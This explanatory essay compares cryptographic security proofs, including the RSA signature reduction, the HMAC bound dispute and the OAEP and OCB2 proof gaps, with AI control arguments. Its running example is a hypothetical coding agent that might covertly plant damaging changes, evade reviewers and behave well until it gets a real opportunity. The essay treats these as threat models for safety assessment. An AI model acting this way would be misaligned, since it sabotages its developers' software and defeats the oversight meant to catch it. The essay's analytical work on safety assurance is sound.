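# When worst-case adversarial safety arguments for AI give real assurance

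## Safety arguments that treat the model as an adversary

A worst-case argument is an argument that a system stays safe no matter what an adversary with stated knowledge, abilities and resources does to make it fail. Cryptographers have reasoned this way since the 1980s to show that a cipher or a signature resists every attacker of a given strength. More recently, AI safety researchers have applied the same reasoning with the AI model itself as the adversary. In this kind of argument, called a control argument, a developer accepts that its model might try to cause a stated harm, but claims that the model could not succeed in a given deployment.

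Suppose a company runs a coding agent, an AI model that writes and edits software with little supervision, for 100,000 tasks a year. The company tells an outside assessor that the agent will not plant a damaging change unnoticed in any task, even if it is looking for a chance to do so. Developers already assess this kind of harm. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed "Code backdoors to help future misaligned models" among the risk pathways in its February 2026 report. (A backdoor is a hidden flaw that someone can exploit later, and a misaligned model is one with aims its developers did not intend.) The assessor needs to know what the company has shown if its argument is sound. Cryptography is a good place to start because cryptographers have to write down every part of such an argument.

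### A small security reduction

A digital signature lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. One of the simplest schemes uses a trapdoor function, which is easy for anyone to compute but hard to reverse without a secret. In RSA, the public key is a pair of numbers (N, e), where N is the product of two large primes. The function is f(x) = xᵉ mod N, the remainder when xᵉ is divided by N. The holder of a secret exponent d can reverse the function by computing f⁻¹(y) = yᵈ mod N.

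To sign a message M, the signer applies a hash function H, which turns a message of any length into a number in the range of f, and then inverts f to get the signature s = f⁻¹(H(M)). Anyone can verify the signature by checking that f(s) = H(M). With the toy key N = 33, e = 3, d = 7, a message whose hash is 2 gets the signature 2⁷ mod 33 = 29, which is valid because 29³ mod 33 = 2.

The scheme needs the hash because, without it, an attacker could pick any number s, compute f(s), and present s as a valid signature on the "message" f(s). In the lecture slides *Random Oracles, FDH, Schnorr, BLS*, Garg (2026) points to another weakness of signing raw messages, which is the multiplicative relations between them. Multiplying the RSA signatures on two raw messages gives a valid signature on their product.

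Bellare and Rogaway (1996), in *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures*, proved that the hashed version of RSA signatures is hard to forge if RSA is hard to invert. Their proof starts from a security game, which specifies what the adversary sees, what it may do and what counts as winning. Here the adversary is a forger that receives the public key and may run for time t. It may request signatures on up to q_sig messages it chooses and hashes of up to q_hash messages. It wins if it produces a valid signature on a message it never asked the signer to sign, and ε is the probability that it wins. The forger may use any method within these limits.

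The proof also depends on two unproved assumptions. The first is that RSA is hard to invert, meaning that an algorithm given a random number y and running for time t′ will find f⁻¹(y) with probability at most ε′. The second is that the hash function is ideal, meaning that it returns a fresh random number for each new message and the same number whenever that message is repeated.

Bellare and Rogaway then suppose that a successful forger exists, and use it to build an inverter. The inverter receives a random y and has to find f⁻¹(y) without the secret exponent. It runs the forger as a subroutine and simulates both the signer and the hash function.

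1. The inverter gives the forger the public key. It then picks a random position j between 1 and q, where q = q_sig + q_hash + 1 is the largest number of messages whose hashes can come up. This is a guess that the forger will end by forging the j-th of them.
2. When the forger asks for the hash of any other message, the inverter picks a random number r, keeps it, and answers f(r). Because f only shuffles the numbers in its range, f(r) is as random as an ideal hash would be.
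3. When the forger asks for the hash of the j-th message, the inverter answers y. That number is random too, so the forger cannot tell that anything is different.
4. When the forger asks for a signature, the inverter looks up the r that it kept for that message (hashing the message first if it is new) and returns it. The signature is valid, since f(r) is the message's hash. If the forger asks for a signature on the j-th message, the inverter has no answer and gives up.
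5. The forger finally outputs a message and a signature s. If the message is the j-th, then f(s) = y, and s is the number the inverter was looking for.

Nothing the forger sees depends on j, so the guess is right with probability at least 1/q. When it is right, the inverter cannot get stuck in step 4, because a successful forger never requests a signature on the message it forges. The inverter therefore succeeds with probability at least ε/q, in roughly the forger's running time plus one RSA computation per message. If every inverter succeeds with probability at most ε′, then a forger's success probability is at most q × ε′.

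A security reduction is a proof that anyone who breaks a scheme could also solve a problem believed to be hard. Its tightness gap, q, is the factor by which the guarantee weakens between the hard problem and the scheme.

The proof does not depend on how the forger works. Any method of forging, including one nobody had imagined in 1996, could be turned into a method of inverting RSA, so the argument covers the worst case. But the conclusion holds only for attacks allowed in the proof's security game. A thief who copies the secret key from the signer's computer can forge signatures at will without inverting RSA.

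### Control among the kinds of safety argument

AI developers use a looser form of argument borrowed from engineering, called a safety case. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Six industries in the United Kingdom use safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes what one might look like for advanced AI. The developer would argue that the probability of a catastrophe during a set period of deployment is below some threshold, for example 0.1%. The paper sorts the possible arguments into four kinds and illustrates them with reasons a robber would not steal a diamond.

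An analogy with a robber who might steal a diamond illustrates four kinds of safety argument. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot walk. In a control argument, he could take the diamond if he were free, but he is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, he could take it but won't, perhaps because he is firmly committed to the law. In a deference argument, the owner relies on the manager of a security service, who says that the diamond is safe. The manager stands for an AI adviser whose judgment is at least as reliable as that of human decision-makers.

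The first three arguments depend on different claims. An inability argument has to show that the model could not cause harm in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed, so it stops working as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expect that a model able to automate half of all cognitive work would also have some of the dangerous abilities. A trustworthiness argument has to establish what the model would do given a real opportunity to cause harm, but a model that behaves well only until then would look the same as a trustworthy one in most tests. The control argument avoids both difficulties by assuming that the model has the ability and the intent to cause harm, so it depends entirely on the safeguards and the people who tested them.

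The coding agent shows why a developer might want to treat its model as an adversary. A competent coding agent can write a damaging change, so the developer can't argue that the agent is incapable of it. The developer can argue that the agent doesn't aim to cause damage, or that someone would notice the change. Only the second argument still holds if the developer is wrong about the agent's aims.

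Clymer and colleagues also set out the premises of a control argument. It assumes that nobody can steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), since a thief could run it without the safeguards. It also assumes that a red team, meaning people or AI systems that play the adversary in a test, has listed the strategies that the model or its users might try, and has designed safe "proxy tasks" to stand in for the dangerous ones. The model must fail those tasks even after extra training that reliably brings out its full ability, and must keep failing them throughout the deployment. Finally, the red team must be "sufficiently competitive" with the model and its users at finding strategies. If the argument assumes that a component is reliable, such as a second AI system that checks the first, that component needs its own trustworthiness argument.

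Published assessments mix these kinds of argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its section on misalignment on eight claims. Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is about ability. Claim 3, that undiscovered severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, is about aims. Claims 5 and 6 are about mitigation. An assessor has to separate these claims, because only reasoning that would still hold if the model had bad aims counts as a worst-case argument. Claim 6 is the closest to one because it assumes pervasive misalignment and addresses what would follow, but Anthropic calls mitigation in that case only "somewhat likely". Anthropic has not presented these documents as proofs of safety. In its 2025 pilot report, it distinguished its assessment from a safety case and described the task as laying out the existing level of risk.

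### The same components in both

*Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019), a survey of the pair's own critiques over fifteen years, divides a security proof into four components. The first is a precise description of the protocol, including the choice of parameters, the generation of keys and any subsidiary checks. The second is a definition of the adversary, covering its goal, how it can interact with the protocol and its computing power. The third is a statement of the assumptions, and the fourth is a proof that one of those assumptions must be false if an adversary can succeed. Ideally, there is also a fifth step, in which someone explains to practitioners what the theorem guarantees without overstating it. Koblitz and Menezes prefer the word "argument" to "proof" because outsiders take "proof" to mean certainty and feel no need to read further. They hold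 a minority position in a field whose leading conferences expect a proof with every new protocol.

Each component has a counterpart in a control argument.

| Component | Signature scheme | Control argument | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol description | How the signer makes keys, hashes, signs and verifies | The model, its permissions, the safeguards and the people who run them | The agent, the code it can reach, and every check between a change and the finished product |
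| Definitions | The forger sees the public key and signatures of its choice; one new valid signature wins | What the model knows and can do, and which outcome counts as the harm | The agent knows the code and perhaps the checks; one damaging change that nobody notices wins |
| Assumptions | RSA is hard to invert; the hash is ideal | The red team finds strategies about as well as the model could; the trusted components are reliable | The testers are as resourceful as the agent; the checks work on real tasks as they did in the test |
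| Proof | Any successful forger yields an inverter | Reasoning from test results to the claim that every strategy within the limits fails | Reasoning from the testers' failed attempts to 100,000 real tasks |
| Interpretation | A limit on the chance of forgery, for a given key size and number of queries | A level of risk for one deployment over one period | What the company's customers may conclude about a year of use |

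The first two rows carry over well. An AI developer can describe its deployment as carefully as a cryptographer describes a protocol, and can fix in advance what the adversary knows and what counts as a win. This takes some work for the coding agent, because "damaging" and "unnoticed" both need definitions. A reviewer might catch the change before release, or an engineer might find it two years later, and the company has to decide which of these counts as noticing. It also has to decide whether its claim covers each single task or all the tasks in a year, since the first claim is much weaker.

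### A studied problem or a test result

Control arguments differ from Bellare and Rogaway's proof in the kind of premise they rest on. The proof assumes that RSA is hard to invert. That problem has an exact statement, is the same for everyone, and has been under public attack by researchers since the late 1970s. A control argument usually rests on a test in which a red team tried to cause the harm and failed, so it assumes that the red team was sufficiently competitive. The evidence for that assumption concerns one team, working for a limited time on one version of one system. Much of this evidence no longer applies when the developer replaces the model, whereas a new signature scheme can rest on the same RSA problem.

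A test also covers less than the reduction, which converts every possible forger into an inverter, including forgers nobody has thought of. Nobody knows how to convert an arbitrary plan for slipping a damaging change past reviewers into a solution to some famous problem. A red team can report only on the plans it tried, so extending its results to all other plans requires a judgment about how good the team was. Clymer and colleagues think developers can defend this judgment for moderately capable models, because the red team has private knowledge of the safeguards, can try again after each failure and can use AI assistance. They doubt it will hold for systems whose output is beyond human ability, since such a system might also devise plans that the red team could not.

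METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is real evidence about how the model usually behaves, but much weaker evidence about an adversarial model, which might have good reason to avoid causing incidents for a few weeks.

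Outsiders also have less access to the evidence in AI safety than in cryptography. Anyone with a computer can try to invert RSA. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of its August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but they were judging the company's account of its evidence and could not repeat the tests.

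To give arguments about AI security a mathematical basis, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) define a security game for AI systems in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. They follow the cryptographer's method of reducing security to "a well studied computational problem". Their adversary is an outsider who might tamper with the training data or with what the system reads. They define security as protection against malicious actors other than the model, so their definition excludes the adversary in a control argument, which is the model itself. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes that harder case in its research agenda. Its *Information Theory and Cryptography* lists as open problems whether anyone can prove limits on what a model can conceal in its written output, and when it is possible to detect a backdoor in a model before something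 triggers it.

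## Deciding how strong an adversary to assume

Nobody can properly test or dispute the coding company's claim as it stands, because it doesn't specify what the agent knows, what it can alter or how often it may try. A security game has to specify all three. For outside attackers, Villa and colleagues do this with a list of switches. Separate switches show whether the attacker can see inside the model, tamper with the training data, and alter what the model reads in use. If a switch is off, the claim does not cover attackers with that power. A developer can draw up the same kind of list when the adversary is the model.

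### The coding agent's game

| Question | Vague version | Precise version |
|---|---|---|
| What does the agent know? | It may know about the checks | It has read the company's code and the written design of every check. It does not know passwords or the choices that the company makes at random during the year |
| What can it touch? | It works on our software | It can change the files that belong to its current task. It cannot change the checks, its own weights or its training data |
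| How many attempts does it get? | We would catch it | It gets 100,000 tasks in one year, but the first change that anyone identifies as damaging ends the deployment |
| Can copies cooperate? | (not mentioned) | All copies count as one adversary with one plan. They cannot exchange messages during the year |
| What counts as a win? | A damaging change goes unnoticed | The company releases software in which a change by the agent gives outsiders access to customers' data, and nobody reported the change before the release |

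The company can now make the refutable claim that no strategy within these limits has more than a 1% chance of winning during the year.

The definition of a win leaves out intent. An accidental flaw that exposes customers' data counts as much as a planted one, so the assessor does not have to infer the agent's aims from its code. But the company then has to define damage narrowly, because all software has bugs and the claim would be false within days if every harmful bug counted as a win.

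The rule about attempts can greatly change the agent's chance of success. Suppose each damaging change has a 1% chance of getting past the checks, independently of the others. If the first detection ends the deployment, the agent has a 1% chance of succeeding, because it can't try again after a failure. If the company only rejects the change and lets the agent continue, the probability that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The company can use the 1% figure only if it really would shut down a profitable agent over one bad change.

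Cryptographers do not need a separate rule about cooperation, because a single algorithm can represent a group of cooperating attackers. Copies of an AI model have the same weights and so probably the same aims. A company that treats each copy as a separate adversary therefore needs to give a reason.

A company that rejects everything the agent writes can still never lose this game. Villa and colleagues address this with a second game, called completeness, which tests whether a system does its job when no adversary is present. The coding company could promise, for example, that 95% of the agent's ordinary work will pass the checks.

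### Why a stronger adversary can make a weaker argument

A cautious company might settle every doubtful entry in the table in the adversary's favour. Many cryptographers have reasoned this way. Koblitz and Menezes quote lecture notes by Mihir Bellare and Shafi Goldwasser in which a proof against a more powerful class of adversaries is "a better result" than one against a weaker class.

Koblitz and Menezes reply that strengthening the adversary strengthens the theorem's assumption as well as its conclusion. If the adversary may use extraordinary means, the algorithm that the reduction builds from it may use them too, so the underlying problem has to be hard even for someone with those means. Neither theorem therefore implies the other, and the evidence for the original assumption may not support the stronger one.

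This happened with HMAC, a widely used message authentication code. Two parties who share a secret key use it to compute a short tag for each message, and the tag shows the receiver that the message came from the other party. HMAC applies a hash function twice, using the key each time. Proofs usually deal first with a close relative called NMAC. Its hash function cuts a message into blocks and feeds them one by one through a small compression function, whose output is c bits long (128 for MD5).

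An early security proof for NMAC assumed that attackers could not find collisions, meaning two messages with the same hash. Later attacks showed that this assumption was false for two common hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1. Bellare (2006), in *New Proofs for NMAC and HMAC*, proved NMAC secure without it, assuming only that attackers cannot tell the compression function, used with a secret key, from a random function.

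The reduction starts from an attacker that sees the tags of q messages, each up to m blocks long. Unless this attacker breaks the outer hashing step directly, its success depends on two of its messages colliding inside NMAC. Bellare uses such a pair to build a distinguisher, an algorithm that tells the compression function from a random one. The distinguisher could run the attacker to get a pair, but that would take as long as the attack itself. Some pair of messages up to the given length must be the most useful to the distinguisher, so Bellare instead considered a distinguisher with that pair already written into its code. This distinguisher certainly exists and runs very fast, but nobody knows a practical way to find the pair. Koblitz and Menezes call such an algorithm non-constructible, while much of the literature calls it "non-uniform".

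The main term in Bellare's bound on the attacker's success is about q² × m × ε, where ε is the most that any such fast distinguisher can achieve. The bound guarantees nothing once this product reaches 1. To estimate ε, Bellare assumed that the best attack on the compression function is to guess keys. In the time available, a distinguisher can try roughly m of the 2ᶜ possible keys, so ε is about m/2ᶜ. The guarantee therefore holds until q reaches about 2^(c/2)/m. For NMAC with MD5 and messages of up to 2²⁰ blocks, that is 2⁶⁴/2²⁰ = 2⁴⁴ messages, or about 18 trillion.

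Koblitz and Menezes objected that ε has to cover non-constructible attacks too, because Bellare's own distinguisher is one. Some of these attacks do far better than guessing keys. One uses the input y₀ for which the fifth bit of the compression function's output is 1 under the largest share of keys. That bit is in effect a coin toss for each of the 2¹²⁸ keys, so the number of keys that give 1 will differ from half by something like 2⁶⁴. An attacker who has been told y₀ can ask for the function's value there and guess from the fifth bit, with an advantage of about 2⁶⁴/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁶⁴. Guessing keys in the time allowed achieves only 2⁻¹⁰⁸. With ε at 2⁻⁶⁴, the guarantee covers at most 2²² messages, or about 4 million, and it may cover fewer because better non-constructible attacks may exist.

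### What the HMAC dispute settled

Koblitz and Menezes published their criticism in February 2012 and called the problem a "fundamental flaw" in the proof. *The HMAC brawl* (Bernstein 2012) collects the reactions. Bellare strongly objected to the word "flaw". The cryptographer Yehuda Lindell wrote that there was "NO FLAW here whatsoever", because the proof was correct in a framework that allows non-constructible algorithms. The cryptographer Jonathan Katz, in the words Bernstein quotes, was concerned that Menezes would be giving an invited talk at Eurocrypt, one of the field's main conferences, and did not address the mathematics. In an email that Koblitz and Menezes later quoted, Bellare defended the proof, writing that a framework with concrete numbers is "inherently non-uniform" and that he had not expected readers who were unfamiliar with this.

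Bellare's theorem follows from its premise, and within a month the critics had replaced "flaw" with a "defect from a practice-oriented standpoint". Koblitz and Menezes (2013) kept that description in the published paper, *Another look at HMAC*.

Bellare abandoned the figure of 2⁴⁴ in the full version of his paper, dated April 2014, where he accepted that his earlier conjectures about the compression function had been over-optimistic. He based his new estimate on the slower distinguisher, which gets its messages by running the attacker. Its running time grows with q, so ε is about q/2ᶜ and the guarantee lasts until q reaches 2^(c/3)/m^(1/3), which is 2³⁶ in the MD5 example.

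| How the distinguisher gets its messages | Attacks considered when estimating ε | Guarantee for NMAC-MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Written into its code | Only attacks that someone could find | 2⁴⁴ messages (the mismatch) |
| Written into its code | All attacks that exist | At most 2²² messages |
| By running the attacker | Only attacks that someone could find | About 2³⁶ messages |

The figure in the first row is the largest only because it combines a reduction for one class of adversary with evidence about another. None of the three figures describes a real attack. The best attack that Bellare cites needs about 2⁵⁴ messages in this setting, so the dispute changed how much the proof guaranteed but did not change how hard NMAC is to break.

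The two sides still disagree about how serious the mistake was. Koblitz and Menezes (2014), in *Response to Crypto 2014 Paper by Gaži, Pietrzak, and Rybár*, rejected the word "overoptimistic" and called Bellare's interpretation "simply wrong". They also admitted that a preliminary version of their HMAC paper had mistakenly claimed a better bound for NMAC. Pietrzak (2013), in *A Closer Look at HMAC*, contradicted that claim with a matching attack.

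Researchers disagree more broadly about whether practical proofs should allow non-constructible adversaries at all. In *Another look at non-uniformity*, Koblitz and Menezes (2012) called allowing them "unnatural and undesirable". Koblitz (2019) acknowledged in a talk abstract a "near consensus" among theoreticians in favor of allowing them.

The majority has a good reason for its view, since real attackers prepare. MIT's course handout *Non Uniform Computation* gives the example of Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which two parties agree on a secret key using public numbers that many other users may share. When those numbers were fixed, attackers could do most of the work in advance. A definition that ruled out all preparation would have missed this attack, but one that sets no limit on preparation needs an assumption that nobody has tested. Bellare wrote that it was "not clear" what the right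 assumption for his faster reduction would be.

### Evidence about a different adversary

A control argument can contain the same mismatch without any equations. Suppose the coding company grants that its agent knows the full design of every check, but claims that the agent would still fail to get a damaging change into a release. As evidence, it reports that ten engineers with the same design documents tried for a month and never succeeded. The engineers had the knowledge that the argument assumes, but they may not have had the agent's abilities. If the agent is better at this kind of work, their failure does not show that it would fail.

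Readers can easily miss this because granting the agent full knowledge makes the whole argument look cautious. Koblitz and Menezes complained that nothing in Bellare's 2006 paper alerted readers to the stronger adversary in its hypothesis. An assessor can guard against this by writing out one game for the claim and one for the test, then comparing them line by line.

Conservative assumptions about knowledge usually pass this comparison. The company can give its testers the same permissions as the agent and every document the agent might have read, so the claim and the evidence become stronger together. Cryptographers do something similar when they publish the whole design of a cipher and keep only the key secret.

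Ability is harder because the company cannot give its testers the agent's skill. It can instead have the model play the adversary, after the extra training that Clymer and colleagues require to bring out its full ability. The company then has to show that the model performed as well as it could, which is one of the difficulties in using any test to stand in for the worst case.

The mismatch is also more dangerous here than it was for HMAC. The attack that reduced NMAC's guarantee to 2²² depends on an input that nobody can find, so it never threatened users, and Bellare could reasonably go back to considering only adversaries that someone could build. An agent more capable than its testers, however, can use that advantage. The company could make its argument valid again by limiting the claim to adversaries no more capable than its engineers, but the agent it has deployed might be more capable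 than they are.

### The cost of too much pessimism

No design is safe against an agent that knows every secret, can alter every check and can outwit every reviewer. If a company assumes such an adversary to avoid the difficulties above, its safety argument will give it no reason to prefer a careful design to a careless one.

Milder pessimism can also mislead by making a safer system look hardly better than a weaker one. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) gives strong evidence that attacks exist on several standard systems, including the AES-128 cipher, that take considerably fewer than the 2¹²⁸ steps these systems should withstand. These attacks don't threaten users, because finding one would take more computation than carrying out an ordinary attack, but the usual definition of security ignores the work of finding it. For the elliptic curve P-256, for instance,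 the definition counts the attack's roughly 2⁸⁵ steps but not the roughly 2¹⁷⁰ steps of preparation it requires.

Bernstein and Lange show how this could easily lead a designer to pick the weaker of two systems. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a finite number system called a field, and a designer might choose between a field with 2²¹⁰ elements and one with 2²¹¹. A known method breaks systems that use the smaller field in 2⁹¹ steps, rather than the 2¹⁰⁴ designers would have expected. Specialists agree that the larger field is much safer. But under the usual definition, the smaller field has a security level of only 2⁷⁰, because of an attack that would take 2¹⁴⁰ steps to find. Since 2⁹¹ is more than 2⁷⁰, the known method appears not to matter, and the larger field seems to offer almost no benefit.

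The coding company could make the same mistake. Suppose one design lets the agent change only the files for its current task, while another lets it change anything the company owns. An assessor who assumes the agent can get around any technical barrier has to rate the two designs as equally safe, so the company has no safety reason to pay for the more restrictive one.

### Choosing limits that can be defended

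Bernstein and Lange want the set of assumed attacks to include every feasible attack but exclude infeasible ones that cryptanalysts have never studied. They recommend counting the resources needed to find an attack as well as those needed to run it. AI developers need similar care with time limits. An agent that may spend only an hour on each task can still use everything it learned in months of training, which the developer has already completed. A limit on running time is therefore a poor guide to what the agent can do.

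The company can enforce some of the limits in the coding agent's game, such as which files the agent may change, whether copies can exchange messages, and whether one detection ends the deployment. An assessor can check these by inspecting the system. The agent's ability has to be estimated, so the estimate needs a margin for error and a rule for when to revise it. Replacing the agent with a newer version should end the game, even midway through the year.

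A company should also decide what its agent might be able to do before it decides how much checking to pay for. If it starts from the checks it can afford, it will always find an adversary that they would stop. Sahai (2026) follows the same order in *A note on adversary running times*, first fixing the adversary's running time at 2^κ steps, where κ is a chosen security level, and then asking how much time honest parties need to protect themselves.

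When it is unclear which adversary to assume, a company can report more than one result. Bellare's revised paper does this, with separate results for a distinguisher that runs the attacker and for one that has the messages built in. The coding company might report a 0.2% chance that an agent no more capable than its testers wins, and a 1% chance for an agent that gets damaging changes past the checks five times as often. A customer who could accept the first figure but not the second would know to ask for evidence about the agent's ability.

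## Checking the reasoning for gaps

Once a developer has specified the adversary and its limits, an assessor has to check that the conclusion follows from the premises. A proof gap is a step that does not follow from the premises or earlier steps, whether or not the conclusion is true.

Koblitz and Menezes describe a small gap that anyone can check by hand. It is in the security proof for screening, a quick way to verify many RSA signatures at once. The verifier multiplies all the signatures together, raises the product to the power e, and compares the result with the product of the messages' hashes. The designers' proof assumed that all the messages in a batch are different, but their security definition did not require this. With e = 3, an adversary can take a genuine message M with signature s, replace s with s × H(M′), and add three copies of an unsigned message M′, each with the "signature"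 1. The cube of the product of the signatures is then H(M) × H(M′)³, which is also the product of the four hashes, so the batch passes although nobody signed M′.

That proof had one unstated premise. Gaps in longer proofs are harder to see, but they often have the same cause.

### The missing step in OAEP

Applying RSA directly to a message is a poor way to encrypt it, because the same message always gives the same ciphertext. OAEP, which Bellare and Rogaway published in 1994, first mixes the message with random bits. It became the industry standard for RSA encryption. Cryptographers widely believed that its designers had proved it secure with any trapdoor function, and nobody noticed the flaw in the proof for seven years.

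To encrypt a message x, the sender adds a row of zeros to it, picks a random string r, and uses two hash functions, G and H, which the proof treats as ideal:

- s = G(r) ⊕ (x followed by zeros)
- t = H(s) ⊕ r
- ciphertext y = f(s followed by t)

The operation ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ, so applying the same string twice cancels out. The receiver inverts f to get s and t, computes r = H(s) ⊕ t, and recovers the message from G(r) ⊕ s. If the zeros are missing, the receiver rejects the ciphertext.

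In the security game, the adversary names two messages, receives a target ciphertext y₀ that encrypts one of them, and must tell which. It may request the decryption of any other ciphertext, both before and after it sees y₀. The reduction has to turn a winning adversary into an inverter for f. The inverter has no secret key, so it answers decryption requests using a list of every value at which the adversary has queried G or H. For each request, it re-encrypts using each r and s on the list and rejects the ciphertext if none of the results match. Rejecting seemed safe because anyone who had not queried G(r) and H(s) could get the zeros right only by luck.

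Shoup, in *OAEP Reconsidered*, pointed out that whoever encrypted the target also used the hash functions, at values r₀ and s₀ that are not on the adversary's list. An adversary might therefore turn y₀ into a different ciphertext that reuses r₀, without ever asking for G(r₀). It would pick a string Δ and aim for

- s = s₀ ⊕ (Δ followed by zeros)
- t = t₀ ⊕ H(s₀) ⊕ H(s)

The receiver then computes r = H(s) ⊕ t = H(s₀) ⊕ t₀ = r₀, finds the zeros in place, and returns the target message XORed with Δ. If Δ is 0011 and the reply is 0101, the target message is 0110. The inverter would wrongly reject this ciphertext. Giving the inverter r₀ and s₀ would not help, because together they reveal f⁻¹(y₀), which it is supposed to learn from the adversary.

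An adversary could build such a ciphertext if f left s readable and let anyone alter t in a controlled way without knowing t. Shoup could not construct a trapdoor function like this, but he showed that no proof treating f and the adversary as black boxes, using only their inputs and outputs, can rule one out. Bellare and Rogaway established only that OAEP resists an adversary that gets no decryptions after seeing the target.

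An ambiguous term helped hide the gap. Bellare and Rogaway gave a valid proof that OAEP has a property they called "plaintext awareness". A 1998 paper gave the same name to a new property, proved that it implies full security, and called OAEP plaintext aware without specifying which meaning applied. Readers could easily combine these statements and believe that a complete proof existed.

The conclusion turned out to be true for RSA, though Shoup wrote that RSA-OAEP is secure "essentially by accident, rather than by design". He proved it for exponent 3, where an algorithm for solving low-degree equations lets the inverter recover the missing part of f⁻¹(y₀). Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues then proved it for every exponent by assuming that an adversary cannot recover even the s part of f⁻¹(y). This assumption is stronger in general, but for RSA it is equivalent to the usual one.

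### The rule that OCB2 broke

The gap in OCB2's security proof, by contrast, left its users open to forgery. OCB2 is a method of authenticated encryption, which hides a message and adds a tag that lets the receiver detect forgeries. Phillip Rogaway published it with a security proof in 2004, and the standards body ISO adopted it in 2009. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) showed how an attacker could forge messages after seeing a single encryption. Inoue and Minematsu had been re-examining the proof for educational purposes.

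OCB2 encrypts a message block by block with a cipher E, such as AES. It combines each input to E with a secret mask, which depends on the block's position and on a number that the sender uses for only one message. It also combines E's output with the same mask, except when it encrypts the last block or computes the tag.

Rogaway's proof treats the double-masked and single-masked versions of E as one component. One part of the proof shows that this component is secure if its user never runs the single-masked version backwards and never uses both versions with the same mask. Another part shows that OCB2 would be secure if the component were ideal. Each part is sound, but combining them requires OCB2 to meet both conditions. Minematsu and Inoue (2018) explain in *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption* that the 2004 paper touched on this requirement only briefly and that OCB2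 can break the second condition.

This happens when an adversary shortens a message. In a two-block message, the first block gets the double mask. If the adversary sends the receiver a one-block ciphertext with the same message number, its only block is also its last, so the receiver uses the single mask in that position. The forgery takes four steps. Here a and b are the masks for the first and second positions, a ⊕ b is the mask for the tag of a one-block message, and ℓ is a fixed block that encodes the length of a full last block.

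1. The adversary asks for the encryption of a message whose first block is ℓ and whose second block is any M₂. It receives C₁ = E(ℓ ⊕ a) ⊕ a and C₂ = M₂ ⊕ E(ℓ ⊕ b).
2. It sends the receiver the single block C₁ ⊕ ℓ, with the tag M₂ ⊕ C₂. This tag equals E(ℓ ⊕ b).
3. The receiver decrypts the block by combining it with E(ℓ ⊕ a), which gives a ⊕ ℓ.
4. The receiver computes the correct tag for that plaintext, E(a ⊕ ℓ ⊕ a ⊕ b) = E(ℓ ⊕ b). The two tags match, so the receiver accepts a message that nobody sent.

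The forgery works every time, whatever cipher OCB2 uses. Within weeks, other cryptographers had extended it to recover the contents of encrypted messages.

Minematsu and Inoue also criticise the 2004 definition of a forgery, which judged the adversary's final ciphertext outside the security game. The proof therefore never counted the receiver's operations when decrypting that ciphertext. The OAEP proof similarly left out the hash values used to make the target ciphertext. In both cases, cryptographers tracked the adversary's requests but overlooked what the honest parties did.

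Using the double mask for the last block as well repairs OCB2 and makes the original argument work. The attack does not affect the earlier OCB1 or the later OCB3. Bernstein (2018) called the OCB2 story "terrifying", though he noted that Rogaway had recommended OCB3 for years.

### Ten flawed proofs and four outcomes

Koblitz and Menezes list ten notable security proofs in which someone later found a fallacy. All ten concern protocols of practical importance, and seven of the proofs appeared at Crypto or Eurocrypt, two leading cryptography conferences.

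| Subject of the proof | Proof published | Flaw explained |
|---|---|---|
| OAEP encryption | 1994 | 2001 (journal version 2002) |
| Signature schemes | 2002 | 2012 |
| Identity-based encryption | 2003 | 2005 |
| GCM authenticated encryption | 2004 | 2012 |
| HMQV key agreement | 2005 | 2007 |
| CBC-MAC and EMAC message authentication | 2005 and 2006 | 2016 |
| Triple encryption | 2006 | 2009 |
| XLS encryption | 2007 | 2014 |
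| Tweakable encryption | 2007 | 2015 |
| Building an ideal cipher from an ideal hash | 2008 | 2011 |

In six of the ten cases, at least seven years passed before anyone published the flaw. A proof's age is therefore weak evidence that it is correct, unless someone has been checking it.

Koblitz and Menezes distinguish four things that can happen after someone finds a flaw:

1. Someone repairs the proof or finds another proof of the same result, perhaps after a small change to the protocol. This happened with EMAC.
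2. Someone proves a weaker result, with stronger assumptions or a larger tightness gap. The proof for CBC-MAC survived with a looser bound. The 2008 proof in the last row of the table used a construction with six rounds, and its replacement needed fourteen.
3. Nobody finds a satisfactory proof, but a convincing informal argument seems to rule out the same attacks.
4. A realistic attack shows that the claimed theorem is false. XLS turned out to be completely insecure, and its designers withdrew it.

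Koblitz and Menezes advise assuming the fourth outcome until someone has established one of the others. This is sensible for an AI safety case too. If an argument has a gap, the developer can no longer use it to show that the agent is safe, although the gap does not show that the agent is dangerous.

### Why reviewers miss flaws

Koblitz and Menezes blame the working habits of their field. Cryptographers publish mainly at conferences, so both authors and reviewers work in a hurry. Authors usually put the security proof in an appendix, which reviewers do not have to read. The proofs are long and full of notation, and checking them brings little recognition. The workload has also grown. Researchers posted fewer than four papers a week to the field's main preprint archive in 2002 and 24 a week in 2018. Bellare and Rogaway themselves wrote that many proofs in cryptography had become "essentially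 unverifiable".

Some papers omit proofs, so readers cannot check them. One paper on verifying batches of signatures said that its earlier techniques would also cover a modified scheme, adding "Details omitted due to page limits." Other cryptographers later broke that scheme.

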